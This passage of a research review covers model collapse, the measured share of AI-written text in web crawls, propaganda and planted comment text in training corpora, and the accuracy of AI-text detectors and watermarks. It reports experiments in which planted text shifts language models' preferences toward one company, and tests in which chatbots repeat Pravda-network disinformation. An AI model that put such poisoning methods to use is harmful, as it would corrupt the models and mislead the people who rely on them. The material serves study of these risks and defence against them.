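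Wang (2026), in *Epidemiology of Model Collapse*, borrows a model of infectious disease. Corpora and language models form two populations. A contaminated model can infect a corpus, and a contaminated corpus can infect a model that trains on it. Corpora recover when curators remove synthetic text, and models recover when developers retrain them on clean data. Contamination persists if the reproduction number R₀ is above 1:

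R₀ = √( β_D × β_M / ((γ_D + μ_D) × (γ_M + μ_M)) )

The subscripts D and M stand for data and models. For each population, β is the monthly rate of infection, γ the rate of recovery and μ the rate at which old members drop out. Wang's baseline figures give an R₀ of 2.62. Curators would have to raise their removal rate from 0.099 to about 0.80 a month to bring it below 1 by cleaning corpora alone. Wang makes clear that these figures are illustrations based on rough estimates. The equations also assume that every model mixes evenly with every corpus. In a simulation where a fifth of the models produced ten times as much traffic as the others, the equations no longer predicted the outcome well. Real use is probably uneven in this way, since a few chatbots write much of the generated text.

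Wang's experiments are more informative than the equations. Each used GPT-2 with 124 million parameters and ran for seven generations after the first. In every generation, a fresh copy of the model trained on a mix of its predecessor's output and new human text. The table shows how much perplexity had risen by the end compared with a chain trained only on human text, whose perplexity stayed at about 33.5.

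| Synthetic share α | WikiText | Shakespeare |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.93 | not run |
| 50% | 2.44 | 4.0 |
| 75% | 5.08 | not run |
| 100% | 93.45 | 187.1 |

Replacing the last quarter of human text with model output did most of the harm, raising the WikiText figure from 5 to 93. When all the text was model output, the variety of word pairs also fell from 0.68 to 0.38, on a scale where 1 means that no pair repeats. A modest supply of new human text prevented most of the damage, although perplexity was still rising slowly at lower shares of model output when the experiment ended.

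Wang then ran 1,088 further runs to test whether the number of generators matters. One, three or five models supplied a fixed amount of synthetic text. With no human text at all, perplexity rose by 87.6 points with one generator and by 85.6 with either three or five. This small benefit is borderline significant (p = 0.047 one-sided, 0.068 two-sided). At a synthetic share of 50%, perplexity rose by 2.20 points with one generator and 2.18 with five, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

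If the generators had made unrelated errors, using five of them should have helped much more. In Dohmatob and colleagues' formula, independent biases from five equal sources would partly cancel, reducing the floor to a fifth. But all of Wang's generators were versions of GPT-2, so they probably shared most of their errors, and their effective number was close to one. Models from different companies might do better, although their mistakes also overlapped in the judging experiments described earlier. Counting generators can therefore overstate how many independent sources a curator has. If a network's operator switches between several similar models, the wording will vary more, but the text may be no better for training.

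### Selection and new information

Learners trained on earlier learners' output do not necessarily get worse. Researchers in cultural evolution study how a language changes when each generation learns it from the last, a process called iterated learning. A generation may fail to pass on useful knowledge, or it may drop irregularities that made the language harder to learn. *Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks* analyses this process in simplified neural networks and predicts that successive networks trained on generated data can settle on a structured, stable dataset. The paper contrasts this with model collapse, but cautions that the theory does not yet cover more realistic networks.

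Selection can make a greater difference, because a good check adds information that the generator lacked. Suppose a model answers 60% of questions correctly, and a checker accepts 95% of its right answers and 10% of its wrong ones. Of the accepted answers, 0.57 / (0.57 + 0.04), or about 93%, are right. The next model can then learn from machine-written data that is much more accurate than its predecessor's raw output. Such checks are easiest when a computer can test the result, for example by running a program or verifying a proof.

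The outcome depends on the quality of the checker. If it accepts right and wrong answers equally often, accuracy stays at 60%. If it accepts 95% of wrong answers but only half of right ones, accuracy falls to 44% in the first round and 29% in the second. The research follows the same pattern. According to *Temperature, Not Knowledge* (2026), Feng and colleagues found in 2024 that verifying synthetic data before training can prevent collapse, whereas Qiao and colleagues found in 2026 that selection can speed it up when the selected data are biased.

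People already select much of the generated text that reaches the web. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a program may post only the version that works, which gives later models a small piece of verified data. Content farm operators also select, but for clicks and advertising income, which have little to do with whether a page is true.

An external check may not always be necessary. *Self-Verification Provably Prevents Model Collapse in Recursive Synthetic Training* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that error grows exponentially over generations unless there is enough real data. It then proves that a model can avoid this growth by filtering its output according to its own confidence. This filtering would give little protection against a planted claim, because a model that has learned a falsehood from many pages may be confident about it.

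Another approach changes the training instead of the data. Generated text contains many words that are easy for a model to predict, and repeated training on them makes it overconfident. *ForTIFAI* (2025) proposes truncated cross-entropy, which uses the ordinary loss of −log q, where q is the probability the model gives the right token, but sets the loss to zero when q is above some threshold. With a threshold of 0.9, a token predicted at 0.95 would have no effect on training, and the model would learn more from rarer words. Models trained this way tolerated 2.3 times as much synthetic data before collapsing. *AI Could Degrade by Learning from Other AIs* (Parker, 2026) describes a study in the journal *npj Artificial Intelligence* with the same method and the same 2.3-fold result, apparently the published version of *ForTIFAI*.

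Truncated cross-entropy delays collapse but doesn't prevent it. *Temperature, Not Knowledge* reports that focal loss, a related method that also gives less weight to easy tokens, leaves a self-trained model underconfident, though adjusting the temperature largely corrects this. Truncated cross-entropy also needs no labels marking text as human or synthetic. Methods that do need them are hard to use when nobody knows where each sample came from, and *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse* (2025) addresses how to avoid collapse in that situation.

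### Machine origin and false identities

Two of the main experiments on model collapse used machine-written stories as their "real" data. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote TinyStories, which Gerstgrasser and colleagues used, and Mixtral, an open model, wrote the stories that Dohmatob and colleagues used. In both studies, "real" meant only that the text came from the same source as the test data. Small models learned well from the large models' stories but badly from repeated imitations of them, so machine authorship alone can't have caused the collapse.

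Dohmatob and colleagues define synthetic data as any data from a distribution that differs from the real one. Their proof therefore applies equally to false or slanted text written by people. The Pravda network's articles would count as synthetic even if people wrote every one. A slant that is rare elsewhere on the web would lead to the same minimum error whether a language model or a newsroom produced it.

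The harm from generated text thus depends on what it adds, how people selected it and how much independent text remains beside it. None of these factors depends on whether one operator is posing as many. Three hundred honest people who publish unedited pages from the same chatbot could push a corpus towards collapse without a Sybil attack, and an operator with 200 domains could publish carefully checked text. Both problems occur in cases like AutoBait, where one operator uses many names to publish cheap text chosen for its advertising value.

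False identities matter because they hide the facts the remedies depend on. A developer who generates training text knows how much of the data is synthetic and how the text was selected, but a curator looking at 200 seemingly independent blogs run by one operator knows neither. The curator could also mistake the blogs for the fresh human writing that kept Wang's models stable.

Old archives offer only partial protection. Schaeffer and colleagues note that the leading laboratories have already collected large amounts of human text, which later models can still use. That text covers older subjects but contains nothing about a company founded last month or an election next year. On such subjects, the first pages a crawler finds may come from a content farm.

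## Measurements of AI-generated text on the web and in crawls

Estimates of the share of web text written by AI range from 10% to 50%, even for roughly the same period. The synthetic share, α, of a corpus built from recent crawls could therefore be small or as large as the human share. Much of the disagreement comes from what each study counts.

Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, took 10,000 random English-language pages from each of 49 Common Crawl snapshots between January 2021 and July 2026. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* covers 5.1 million pages in all languages from 71 snapshots, but leaves out pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text. Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, sampled English-language websites at the time the Internet Archive, a separate library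 of saved web pages, first captured them. *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, by the marketing agency Graphite, covers only articles and listicles, 55,400 of them, all in English and with a publication date.

| Study | What the percentage refers to | Date | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages in one crawl | July 2026 | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | Pages in that crawl dated after ChatGPT's release | July 2026 | 35% |
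| *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* | Pages in all languages in one crawl | August 2026 | 24% |
| *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* | English-only pages in that crawl | August 2026 | 33% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | Newly archived English websites | First half of 2025 | 35% |
| Graphite | New English articles | First quarter of 2026 | 50% |

Graphite's figure covers articles that are mostly AI-written, while the others include human text that AI has edited. All four studies rely at least partly on detectors from the company Pangram, so they probably share some errors, and their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among four independent measurements.

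Changes in wording and punctuation provide some evidence that doesn't depend on a detector. Among pages published since ChatGPT's release, Bestvater and colleagues found 5.8 em dashes per 10,000 words in early 2023 and 11.2 in early 2026. Words that chatbots favour, such as "delve" and "tapestry", rose from 12 to 26 per 10,000. However, people may also be adopting these habits, and the count of favoured words has fallen slightly since late 2025. These measures are therefore better for judging the direction of change than for estimating the percentage of text that is AI-generated.

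### Old pages and new pages

A crawl collects pages of every age, and people wrote nearly all of the pages that went online before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The 10% figure includes these older pages, while the 35% figure excludes them. But only 10% to 15% of pages have a publication date in their code, according to the methodology that the Pew Research Center published with the essay. The 35% figure therefore comes from at most about 1,500 pages, which are not a random subset of the web.

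If 35% of newer pages show signs of AI and the detector wrongly flags 1% of older ones, an overall share of 10% would mean that only about 26% of the pages in the crawl have appeared since ChatGPT's release. If the real fraction is higher, dated pages must contain more AI text than undated ones. That would not be surprising, because dates are most common on news articles and blog posts.

The match with the 35% that Dolezal and colleagues found is partly a coincidence. Their figure describes sites that were new in the first half of 2025. The other figure covers pages published over more than three and a half years, including early 2023, when AI text was still rare, so the share among pages published in 2026 alone is probably above 35%.

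Graphite found that the AI-generated share of new articles reached 36% within a year of ChatGPT's release and 48% within two, and has stayed near 50% since early 2025. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* found that the AI-generated share of all pages rose by 4.6 percentage points a year between February 2023 and January 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that. The share of all pages can keep rising while the share of new articles stays flat. If 20 of 100 pages are AI-generated and people add 20 more, half of them AI-generated, the share rises to 25%. But as the share of all pages approaches 50%, each new batch should raise it by less, so a constant share of new articles can't explain the acceleration. People may be publishing more, or AI may have spread to pages that Graphite excludes, such as those of shops and local businesses. Changes in which sites the crawler visits could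 also contribute.

Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025) notes that some paywalled sites, whose articles are presumably human-written, block Common Crawl. Graphite's sample may therefore underrepresent human-written articles on the web. This matters less for training, because a developer who starts from Common Crawl doesn't get those articles either.

### Two counts of the same archive

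The gap between 10% and 33% is harder to explain, because both figures describe English pages in Common Crawl snapshots taken a month apart and come mainly from the same detector, Open Pangram.

Page length accounts for part of the gap between the two figures. About 58% of the captures in the archive contain at least 500 characters of main text. If the same were true of the sample Bestvater and colleagues used, and every page they flagged was long enough, leaving out the short pages would raise their figure from 10% to 17%. They also tested the plain text that Common Crawl supplies, which usually includes menus and footers, and these may make an AI-written page look more human. The higher figure is based on extracted main text, uses a different cut-off for the detector's score, and includes an adjustment for the AI text the detector misses. It is unclear how much each choice contributes,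 but the higher figure is probably the better guide to training data, because curation also strips out menus and discards very short pages.

Developers combine many years of crawls, so neither figure is the α of an existing corpus. The Olmo developers used 104 crawls, ending in December 2024. At most 36 of these can have come after ChatGPT's release, because Common Crawl published only 36 crawls between that release and August 2026. The growth rates in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* imply that about 16% of English-only pages contained AI text in January 2025. If crawls were equal in size and the older ones contained almost no AI text, less than 6% of the Olmo pages contained AI text before curation. For a developer who used only crawls from the summer of 2026, the starting share would be about a third. Filtering could then raise or lower either share.

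### Where the AI text is

Two studies found different percentages of AI text but ranked top-level domains in the same order. In samples from early 2026, Bestvater and colleagues found signs of AI on 9.4% of .com pages, 4.6% of .org pages and about 1% of .edu and .gov pages. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* reports 29.5% for .com, 14.6% for .org and around 6% for .edu and .gov in August 2026.

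AI text is also more common on sites that few other sites link to. The researchers sorted domains by PageRank and found AI text on 27.5% of pages in the lowest-ranked 90% of domains, compared with 11.6% in the top tier of about 900. The two lowest tiers accounted for nearly four-fifths of the growth in AI text since December 2021. A curator who favoured well-linked sites would therefore lower α but not eliminate it. The top tier also includes platforms such as Wix, where pages take the domain's rank regardless of who wrote them.

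These measurements describe α but don't count the sites' owners. The lowest tiers include a Louisville dog-walking service, a German hair salon and a Swedish rabbit breeder. If such businesses use a chatbot to write their own pages, there is no Sybil attack, but 200 blogs run by one operator would look the same in the data. Manach found that ownership is highly concentrated among French news sites, as it is in some other fields, but that finding can't be extended to small businesses like these.

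Dolezal and colleagues provide some evidence on how much variety AI pages add. They converted each page's text into a list of numbers representing its meaning and compared pages in pairs, on a scale where 1 means the same meaning and values near 0 mean little in common. The average similarity was 0.070 for AI pages, 33% higher than the 0.053 for other pages. Both averages are low because random websites cover very different subjects. Similarity in subject is also weak evidence of whether two pages share mistakes, so these numbers can't be used as the correlation in the formula for the effective number of documents.

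The same study found no significant link between the amount of AI text in a month's sample and the rate of factual errors. The test was weak because 50 people each checked claims from five websites, covering at most 250 sites, or fewer than eight for each of the 33 months. Accuracy could have fallen noticeably without the study detecting it. The result still counts against the idea that AI pages are mostly false, which matters because the harm in Dohmatob and colleagues' formula depends on both the share of synthetic text and how far it departs from the truth.

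### The "one in six" figure

Sina's *AI正在撕裂互联网，AI现在只能吃垃圾食品* (2026), a repost of a Forbes China item, cites an unnamed Northwestern University study as showing that AI had generated one in six of the websites that AI crawlers visit. The study is probably *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), by Allaham and Diakopoulos of Northwestern, which reports a similar fraction for the sources that AI tools cite, not the websites that crawlers visit. They put 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, and found that about 16% of the cited sources were AI-generated.

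The 16% figure is evidence about what people see when a chatbot searches the web. It can't be used as an estimate of α, because search tools choose a few pages that seem to answer a question, while a crawler collects pages in bulk.

### Propaganda in the archive

Deliberate flooding makes up a far smaller part of Common Crawl's archive than ordinary AI text does. By November 2025, the archive held roughly 40,000 pages from the English-language Pravda site, equal to about 0.002% of one monthly crawl of two billion pages. The site makes its pages easy for crawlers to find by publishing a list of their addresses. DFRLab found that this list was growing much faster than the archived portion, so the crawler still had many pages left to collect.

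DFRLab tested whether the base version of Llama 3.1 405B, which has not been trained to act as a chatbot, had absorbed propaganda. It gave the model the opening sentence of a known article and checked whether the model continued with the original text. The model's training data ends in December 2023, before the Pravda network published most of its articles, so the test could not show whether Pravda text gets into models.

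Results for older material were mixed. The model reproduced, almost word for word, a January 2023 RT article about supposed American biological weapons laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had captured that article at least 17 times. The model also completed a press release for a Chinese state television documentary on the Iraq War, but it reproduced nothing from the nearly 10,000 archived pages of Doppelgänger's Reliable Russian News.

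Repetition may explain the difference. Press releases and popular RT stories appear on many websites, and models are more likely to recite passages that appear many times in their training data. A model might be unable to recite any of ten thousand different pages that each appear only once or twice. The 17 captures may have mattered less than copies elsewhere, since deduplication normally removes repeated captures of one page. A recitation test is also poorly suited to finding a Sybil attack. If an operator publishes 200 paraphrases of one claim, a model might learn the claim but be unable to recite any of the paraphrases, because no single wording recurs often enough.

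Evidence from chatbots is more alarming but mostly concerns live search. *AI and Data Voids* (Sadeghi, 2025) describes tests by NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims and sells AI developers a product for blocking them. In March 2025, ten leading chatbots repeated false claims from the Pravda network a third of the time, often citing its pages. By May, some had stopped citing Pravda domains but still repeated Russian disinformation, citing other propaganda sites instead. Blocking one set of identities had not removed the claims, because other sites also carried them.

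The chatbots failed mostly where reliable information was scarce. Russian state media had invented a Danish pilot named Jepp Hansen, supposedly killed in a missile strike on Ukraine, and several chatbots repeated the story as fact. Hardly anything else online used that name, so a few pages were enough to dominate the subject. Nearly all the chatbots answered accurately about the massacre in Bucha, which news organisations had covered extensively in many languages.

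Sadeghi also quotes John Mark Dougan, a pro-Kremlin propagandist, telling a Moscow audience in January 2025 that "we can actually change worldwide AI". Dougan argued that information has more effect when it arrives in more diverse forms. This is close to the reasoning behind a Sybil attack, though his remarks are evidence of intent, not success.

### Planted text in public comments

An operator can also place text on pages that belong to other people. Graf and colleagues estimated how much text in public comments would reach a training corpus, using simulated comments averaging about 38 words. They sampled 181,857 pages from a crawl in December 2025 and found comments on 3.4% of them. The software that extracts readable text kept 71.9% of the simulated comments, and 5.5% of the pages containing those comments passed the Olmo filters. Multiplying the three gives

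0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13% of crawled pages

In the filtering stage, general rules on length, symbols and repetition passed 28.8% of the pages with planted text, the language filter passed 40.4% of those, and the quality classifier passed 47.1% of the remainder, or about 5.5% overall. Deduplication made no difference. The same pages with their original comments passed only slightly more often, at 7.2%, so most rejections were due to the pages themselves rather than the planted text. The same method ruled out advertisements as a route into the corpus, because they load by script and their text never appears in the archived page.

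Graf and colleagues compare the 0.13% with Wikipedia, which supplies 0.067% of the documents in the Olmo corpus. The first figure is a share of crawled pages and the second a share of the documents left after curation, so the two are not directly comparable. If pages with comments survive curation about as often as others, planting comments on all of them would put the text in 3.4% × 71.9%, or about 2.4%, of the final documents. That is far more than Wikipedia's share, but each planted passage is only a few dozen words, while Wikipedia contributes whole articles. The estimate also assumes that every site with a comment section would accept the text, although many moderate comments or block automated ones.

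To test how such text affects a model, the researchers then trained models of five sizes on web text that included a small amount of planted text favouring one of two rivals, such as Boeing over Airbus. They measured how often each model gave new sentences favouring the promoted company a higher probability than the same sentences with the names swapped. Models trained without planted text did so 52% to 55% of the time. The table shows how many percentage points the planted text added, before and after instruction tuning, which trains a model on example conversations so that it can act as a chatbot.

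| Model size (parameters) | Before tuning, 0.001% planted | Before tuning, 0.1% planted | After tuning, 0.001% planted | After tuning, 0.1% planted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 3.0 | 18.6 | 1.8 | 7.4 |
| 150 million | 4.7 | 20.1 | 3.1 | 5.6 |
| 260 million | 6.5 | 19.6 | 4.2 | 4.9 |
| 709 million | 11.1 | 20.7 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 11.2 | 19.0 | 2.3 | 2.6 |

Before tuning, larger models were more sensitive to the smallest dose of planted text. In the largest model, the effect less than doubled when the amount of planted text rose a hundredfold, which fits the earlier evidence that the first few mentions of a fact add the most.

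Instruction tuning removed much of the shift, especially in larger models. With 0.1% planted text, the smallest model kept about 40% of the effect and the largest about 14%. Planted text without question-and-answer labels, which therefore looked more like ordinary writing, shifted the largest model by 18.2 points before tuning but had no effect afterwards.

This is encouraging, but it may not hold for the much larger models that people use. Zhang and colleagues did find that a similar shift survived chatbot training. The test was also small, with 20 new sentence pairs for each pair of companies, so differences of two or three points could be due to chance or to a small lasting preference. Such a preference would be worth money to a company if millions of people asked the model for advice.

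### Whether newer crawls already produce worse models

Dolezal and colleagues argue that AI text is now common enough to make model collapse a practical concern, but they didn't train any models. The most direct test is to train the same model on old and new crawls and compare the results. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues did this in 2024 while building the FineWeb corpus, using a small model for each crawl. Phrases typical of chatbots became much more frequent in crawls after ChatGPT's release, but models trained on those crawls did not do noticeably worse on standard tests.

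The newest crawls in that comparison were from early 2024, when AI text was much rarer. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* puts the share of .com pages with AI text at 7.0% in February and March 2024 and 29.5% in August 2026. In Dohmatob and colleagues' formula, the lowest error a model can reach grows with the square of α, so this increase would multiply that error by about 18. The formula also predicts that the damage shows only when a model has enough data for other errors to become small. Short training runs on small models, like those for FineWeb, are therefore the least likely to reveal it.

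A comparison using crawls from 2026 would be harder to interpret, because crawls have changed in other ways besides the amount of AI text. Allaham and Diakopoulos cite research showing that reputable news sites block AI crawlers more often than sites that spread misinformation do. A model trained on a recent crawl might do worse because the crawl contains less good human writing, regardless of how much AI text it contains. It might also do better on some tests because the crawl contains newer facts or discussions of the test questions. To isolate the effect of AI text, researchers would need to match the crawls by subject and type of site.

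Even a well-matched comparison could miss a Sybil attack if it relied on average loss or standard test scores. A model could do as well as before on both while losing rare facts about local history or learning a false claim from a network of websites. A claim about one obscure company would affect only a handful of tokens among billions, too few to change the average.

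## Tests of AI-text detectors and watermarks

If a detector can estimate α, a curator could also use it to lower α by discarding every page it flags. But filtering requires a more accurate detector than estimation does. Researchers can correct an estimate across many pages if they know how often the detector errs, but knowing this doesn't help a curator identify which of the discarded pages people wrote.

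### How detectors work

Likelihood methods exploit the fact that chatbots mostly choose probable words. A separate language model computes the probability of each token in a text, and a low average loss suggests that a machine wrote it. The average alone is misleading, because a chatbot's story about an odd subject can have a high loss and a person's legal contract a low one. Binoculars, which Hans and colleagues introduced in 2024, adjusts for this with two related models:

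score = loss on the actual text ÷ loss expected if the other model had chosen the words

If a passage has a loss of 2.4 and a model's own choices would have given a loss of 3.2, the score is 2.4/3.2 = 0.75, which suggests that a machine wrote the passage. A passage written by a person on the same subject might have a loss of 3.3 and a score of 1.03.

Trained classifiers learn to tell AI text from human text using examples of known origin. *Pangram 3.1* (Emi, Thai and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's detector as a transformer, the type of network behind chatbots, adapted to classify text. Pangram also looks for human texts that the detector wrongly flags and trains it on them. Its open model scores each text from 0 (human) to 1 (AI). *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) treats scores below 0.16 as human, 0.16 to 0.63 as AI-edited and higher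 scores as AI-generated. Bestvater and colleagues counted every page scoring 0.2 or more, so their estimates include pages that AI only edited.

Two rates describe a detector's accuracy. The true positive rate is the share of AI-written texts it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of human-written texts it flags. A stricter cut-off for flagging texts lowers both rates.

### Accuracy by length, language and editing

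The research institute Epoch AI tested three commercial detectors in June 2026 on passages of about 500 words. The human passages came from 99 established authors and predated 2022. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the AI passages, either from a prompt of a few words or by imitating an author's style from five samples.

| Error | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
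| Human passages flagged | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| Plainly prompted AI passages missed | 0% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Style imitations missed | 10% | 11% | 18% |
| Imitations of scientific writing missed | 25% | 24% | 29% |

These are good results for text that nobody has tried to disguise. But a detector that makes no errors on 495 human passages could still have a false positive rate of up to about 0.6%. At that rate, it would wrongly flag about 12 million pages in a crawl of two billion.

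Measured error rates also depend on how "mixed" verdicts are counted. Epoch AI counted them as misses. Counting them as detections would have cut Pangram's miss rate on imitations from 10% to 6%. But *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found that counting mixed verdicts as AI made false positives much more common on essays submitted before ChatGPT's release.

Detectors make more mistakes on short texts. When Dolezal and colleagues tested Binoculars, it wrongly flagged 35% of human texts of up to ten words and 18% of those of 11 to 50 words. Pangram's version 3 made no mistakes on texts longer than 50 words. *Limits of LLM Text Detectors in Education* (2025) reports that every detector tested became less accurate as essays shrank from about 300 words to 50. A detector would therefore have trouble with planted comments as short as those Graf and colleagues simulated.

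How well a detector works in a language can depend heavily on whether it was trained on that language. *DetectRL-X* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 detectors in eight languages using the F1 score, which combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of AI texts caught. The best classifiers scored above 99% when trained on all eight languages, and one still scored about 98% on languages left out of its training. Binoculars, another of the detectors, scored 76%. When the detectors also had to recognise human text that AI had polished, expanded or condensed, the classifier that had scored 98% on new languages scored 76% on them, compared with 97% on familiar ones. Rewording the AI text lowered its score on the simpler task to 73%.

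The tests in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* show that an off-the-shelf detector can fall short of these figures. Pangram's open model caught 72% of fully AI-generated texts in an English benchmark, but only 36% in a set covering eight other languages. The company's commercial model, Pangram 4, caught 71% of the same non-English texts. If Slovak resembles those eight languages, a curator using the open model would miss a much larger share of the AI text in the Slovak part of a corpus than in the English part.

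Detectors also differ in how they treat joint work by people and AI. In a collection of English essays and scientific texts that people had written with a language model, the open Pangram model flagged 94% and Binoculars 34%. Neither is necessarily wrong, since a curator might want to keep a careful article that its author had an AI tidy up. Even commercial detectors miss a lot of lightly rewritten text. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) found that Pangram wrongly flagged one of 5,000 human abstracts but missed between 26% and 45% of AI-rewritten ones, depending on the field. The miss rate also varied strongly with the version of the language model used.

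Detectors repeatedly struggle with text from newly released models. When Pangram released version 3.3 of its detector, it acknowledged that the detector had been classing some text from the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models as human. A curator who filters a crawl only once, with an old detector, will tend to keep the newest AI text.

Detectors do worst on technical writing. Huang, Pruthi and Dhingra (2026), in *SnapJudge*, removed passages from mathematics-heavy papers and had language models rewrite them. Given text extracted from PDF files, Pangram 4 caught 69% of the prose and 32% of the proofs by five leading models. With its cut-off set for a 0.1% false positive rate, it caught 87% and 66%. At the same false positive rate, Binoculars caught about one in a thousand. Huang and colleagues then trained a detector on images of the passages. It caught 92% of the proofs, apparently because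 images preserve layout clues that text extraction destroys. Curators also extract plain text before filtering, so they may lose the same clues.

### Correcting for the base rate

Even a detector with a low false positive rate can be wrong about many of the pages it flags if AI text is rare. The share of pages flagged has two parts:

flagged = true share × true positive rate + (1 − true share) × false positive rate

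Solving for the true share gives

true share = (flagged − false positive rate) / (true positive rate − false positive rate)

Epidemiologists use the same correction, named after Rogan and Gladen, to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

This formula can be applied to the figures in Pew Research Center's *Signs of AI authorship are less common in .edu and .gov domains*. ChatGPT did not exist in early 2021, so nearly all flags from that time should be false, and the share flagged then estimates the false positive rate. The table assumes a true positive rate of 72%, from the English benchmark above.

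| | .com | .gov |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged in early 2021 | 1.09% | 0.41% |
| Flagged in early 2026 | 9.35% | 0.76% |
| Corrected AI share in early 2026 | 11.6% | 0.5% |
| Share of 2026 flags that are false | 10% | 54% |

About nine in ten .com flags are correct. On .gov, roughly half may be wrong, or 30% at the late-2021 false positive rate of 0.23%. The assumed true positive rate hardly affects these proportions. If the detector caught all AI text, the corrected share of AI text on .com would fall to 8.4%, but 11% of the .com flags would still be false.

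The latest .gov rate, 0.76% of 669 pages, represents only about five flagged pages, so the apparent fall from 1.4–1.7% in 2024 and 2025 could easily be chance. Combining all .gov pages sampled since the start of 2024 gives about 35 flags in 2,587 pages (1.4%), compared with about five in 1,526 pages (0.3%) in 2021 and 2022. On those figures, about a quarter of the recent flags would be false, so the owner of a flagged site would still have good reason to object to being excluded.

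The method assumes that the open model's early flags were mistakes, but some might have been correct, since people were already publishing a little text from older language models. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* tested this by running Pangram 4 on 20,100 pages from before 2022. Pangram 4 flagged two pages, and neither was among the 1,593 that the open model had flagged, so the open model's early flags seem to be mistakes. The method also assumes that the false positive rate has stayed the same since 2021, which is harder to verify. For example, people may have picked up chatbots' writing habits, and web design has changed.

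### What a filter would discard

Suppose a curator removed every page that the detector flagged in the early 2026 sample. Out of 10,000 .com pages, the curator would discard 935, about 96 of them human-written, and miss about 326 AI pages. α among the .com pages would fall from 11.6% to 3.6%. Out of 10,000 .gov pages, the curator would discard 76, between 23 and 41 of them human-written, and α would fall by less than half a percentage point.

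Detectors can have much higher false positive rates on real web pages than on benchmark texts. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* used cut-offs that gave a 1% false positive rate on benchmark texts. On real English-only pages from before 2022, the open Pangram model flagged 4.5% as AI-generated, with rates of 5.2% on .com and 3.4% on .gov. A rate measured on clean essays and articles may not hold for pages full of product lists and footers.

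The worst results were on pages containing both English and another language, where the open model flagged 28.5% of human-written pages as AI. Such pages make up a quarter of the archive's usable text pages, and an estimated 20% of them contained AI text in August 2026. If the detector caught 72% of that AI text, about six in ten of the bilingual pages it discarded would be human-written. Such a filter would remove some of the human-written text that is already scarce in smaller languages.

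Non-native writers of English may face a similar risk. *Style as a Confound* (2026) found that detectors based on simple likelihood scores flagged more than 99% of a large set of academic texts by such writers. A rate that high probably means that the borrowed cut-off was unsuitable for academic prose in general, so the result is weak evidence of how much non-native style contributed.

Requiring two different detectors to agree considerably reduces false positives. Across 1.77 million human pages, the open Pangram model and Binoculars both flagged 5,278, or 0.3%, about as many as would be expected by chance if their mistakes were unrelated. Both flagged 58% of the AI texts in the English benchmark, but only about a third of the texts that people had written jointly with AI.

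Price is another constraint on checking training data. According to The Decoder, Pangram 4 costs $0.05 per 100 words. At 500 words each, the 9.7 billion documents that remained after deduplication in the Olmo pipeline would cost about $2.4 billion to check. The open model is free and processed about 30 pages a second in the web study. At that speed, a thousand machines would need just under four days to check the same number of documents.

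### The limit on telling texts apart

As language models come to write more like people, detection must get harder. Sadasivan and colleagues put a number on this in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023). They measured a detector's performance by its AUROC, the chance that it gives a random AI text a higher score than a random human one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Their result is

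AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

Total variation distance (TV) measures how different AI text is from human text. It is the largest gap between how often a feature occurs in AI text and how often it occurs in human text, over all possible features and combinations of them. TV is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. If the feature with the largest gap occurs in 60% of AI texts and 40% of human ones, TV is 0.2, so no detector can have an AUROC above 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68 or catch more than 21% of AI text at a false positive rate of 1%.

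The theorem doesn't establish how large TV is. Epoch AI's results imply that it is still close to 1 for 500-word passages written from a plain prompt, and smaller for imitations of scientific writing.

Chakraborty and colleagues replied in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) that the limit applies to one text at a time. The gap between the AI and human distributions grows quickly if a detector can examine several independent texts from the same source. For example, if a source has published 101 pages, a detector can use the feature that occurs in 60% of AI texts and 40% of human ones. If it labels the source a machine when more than half of the pages have the feature, it is right about 98% of the time. This is Condorcet's jury theorem with pages in place of jurors. TV for the whole set of pages is at least 0.96, which raises the upper limit on the AUROC above 0.999.

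Judging whole sites is more reliable than judging single pages only to the extent that errors on different pages are unrelated. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* found that false positives cluster within sites, probably because a site's template triggers the detector on page after page. With a correlation of 0.1 between pages, 101 pages provide about as much information as nine independent ones, and a majority vote of nine independent pages is right only 73% of the time. Removing templates before running the detector might restore some of the benefit. Judging whole sites is also difficult on platforms such as Wix, where one domain hosts many authors.

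False identities also weaken this method. If an operator spreads 1,000 pages over 200 domains, each domain has only five pages, and their majority result is right 68% of the time. A curator who knew that one operator ran all the domains could pool the 1,000 pages and almost certainly get the right answer.

### How a watermark works

A watermark avoids guessing from style, because the generator adds a statistical pattern that a matching test can find. In the best-known scheme, from *A Watermark for Large Language Models* by Kirchenbauer and colleagues (2023), the generator takes these steps for each new token:

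1. It combines the previous token with a secret key and uses the result to start a random-number generator.
2. The random numbers divide the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. The division looks arbitrary to anyone without the key, and changes from token to token.
3. The generator raises the probability of every green token, for example by multiplying its odds by about 7.4, and then picks the next token as usual.

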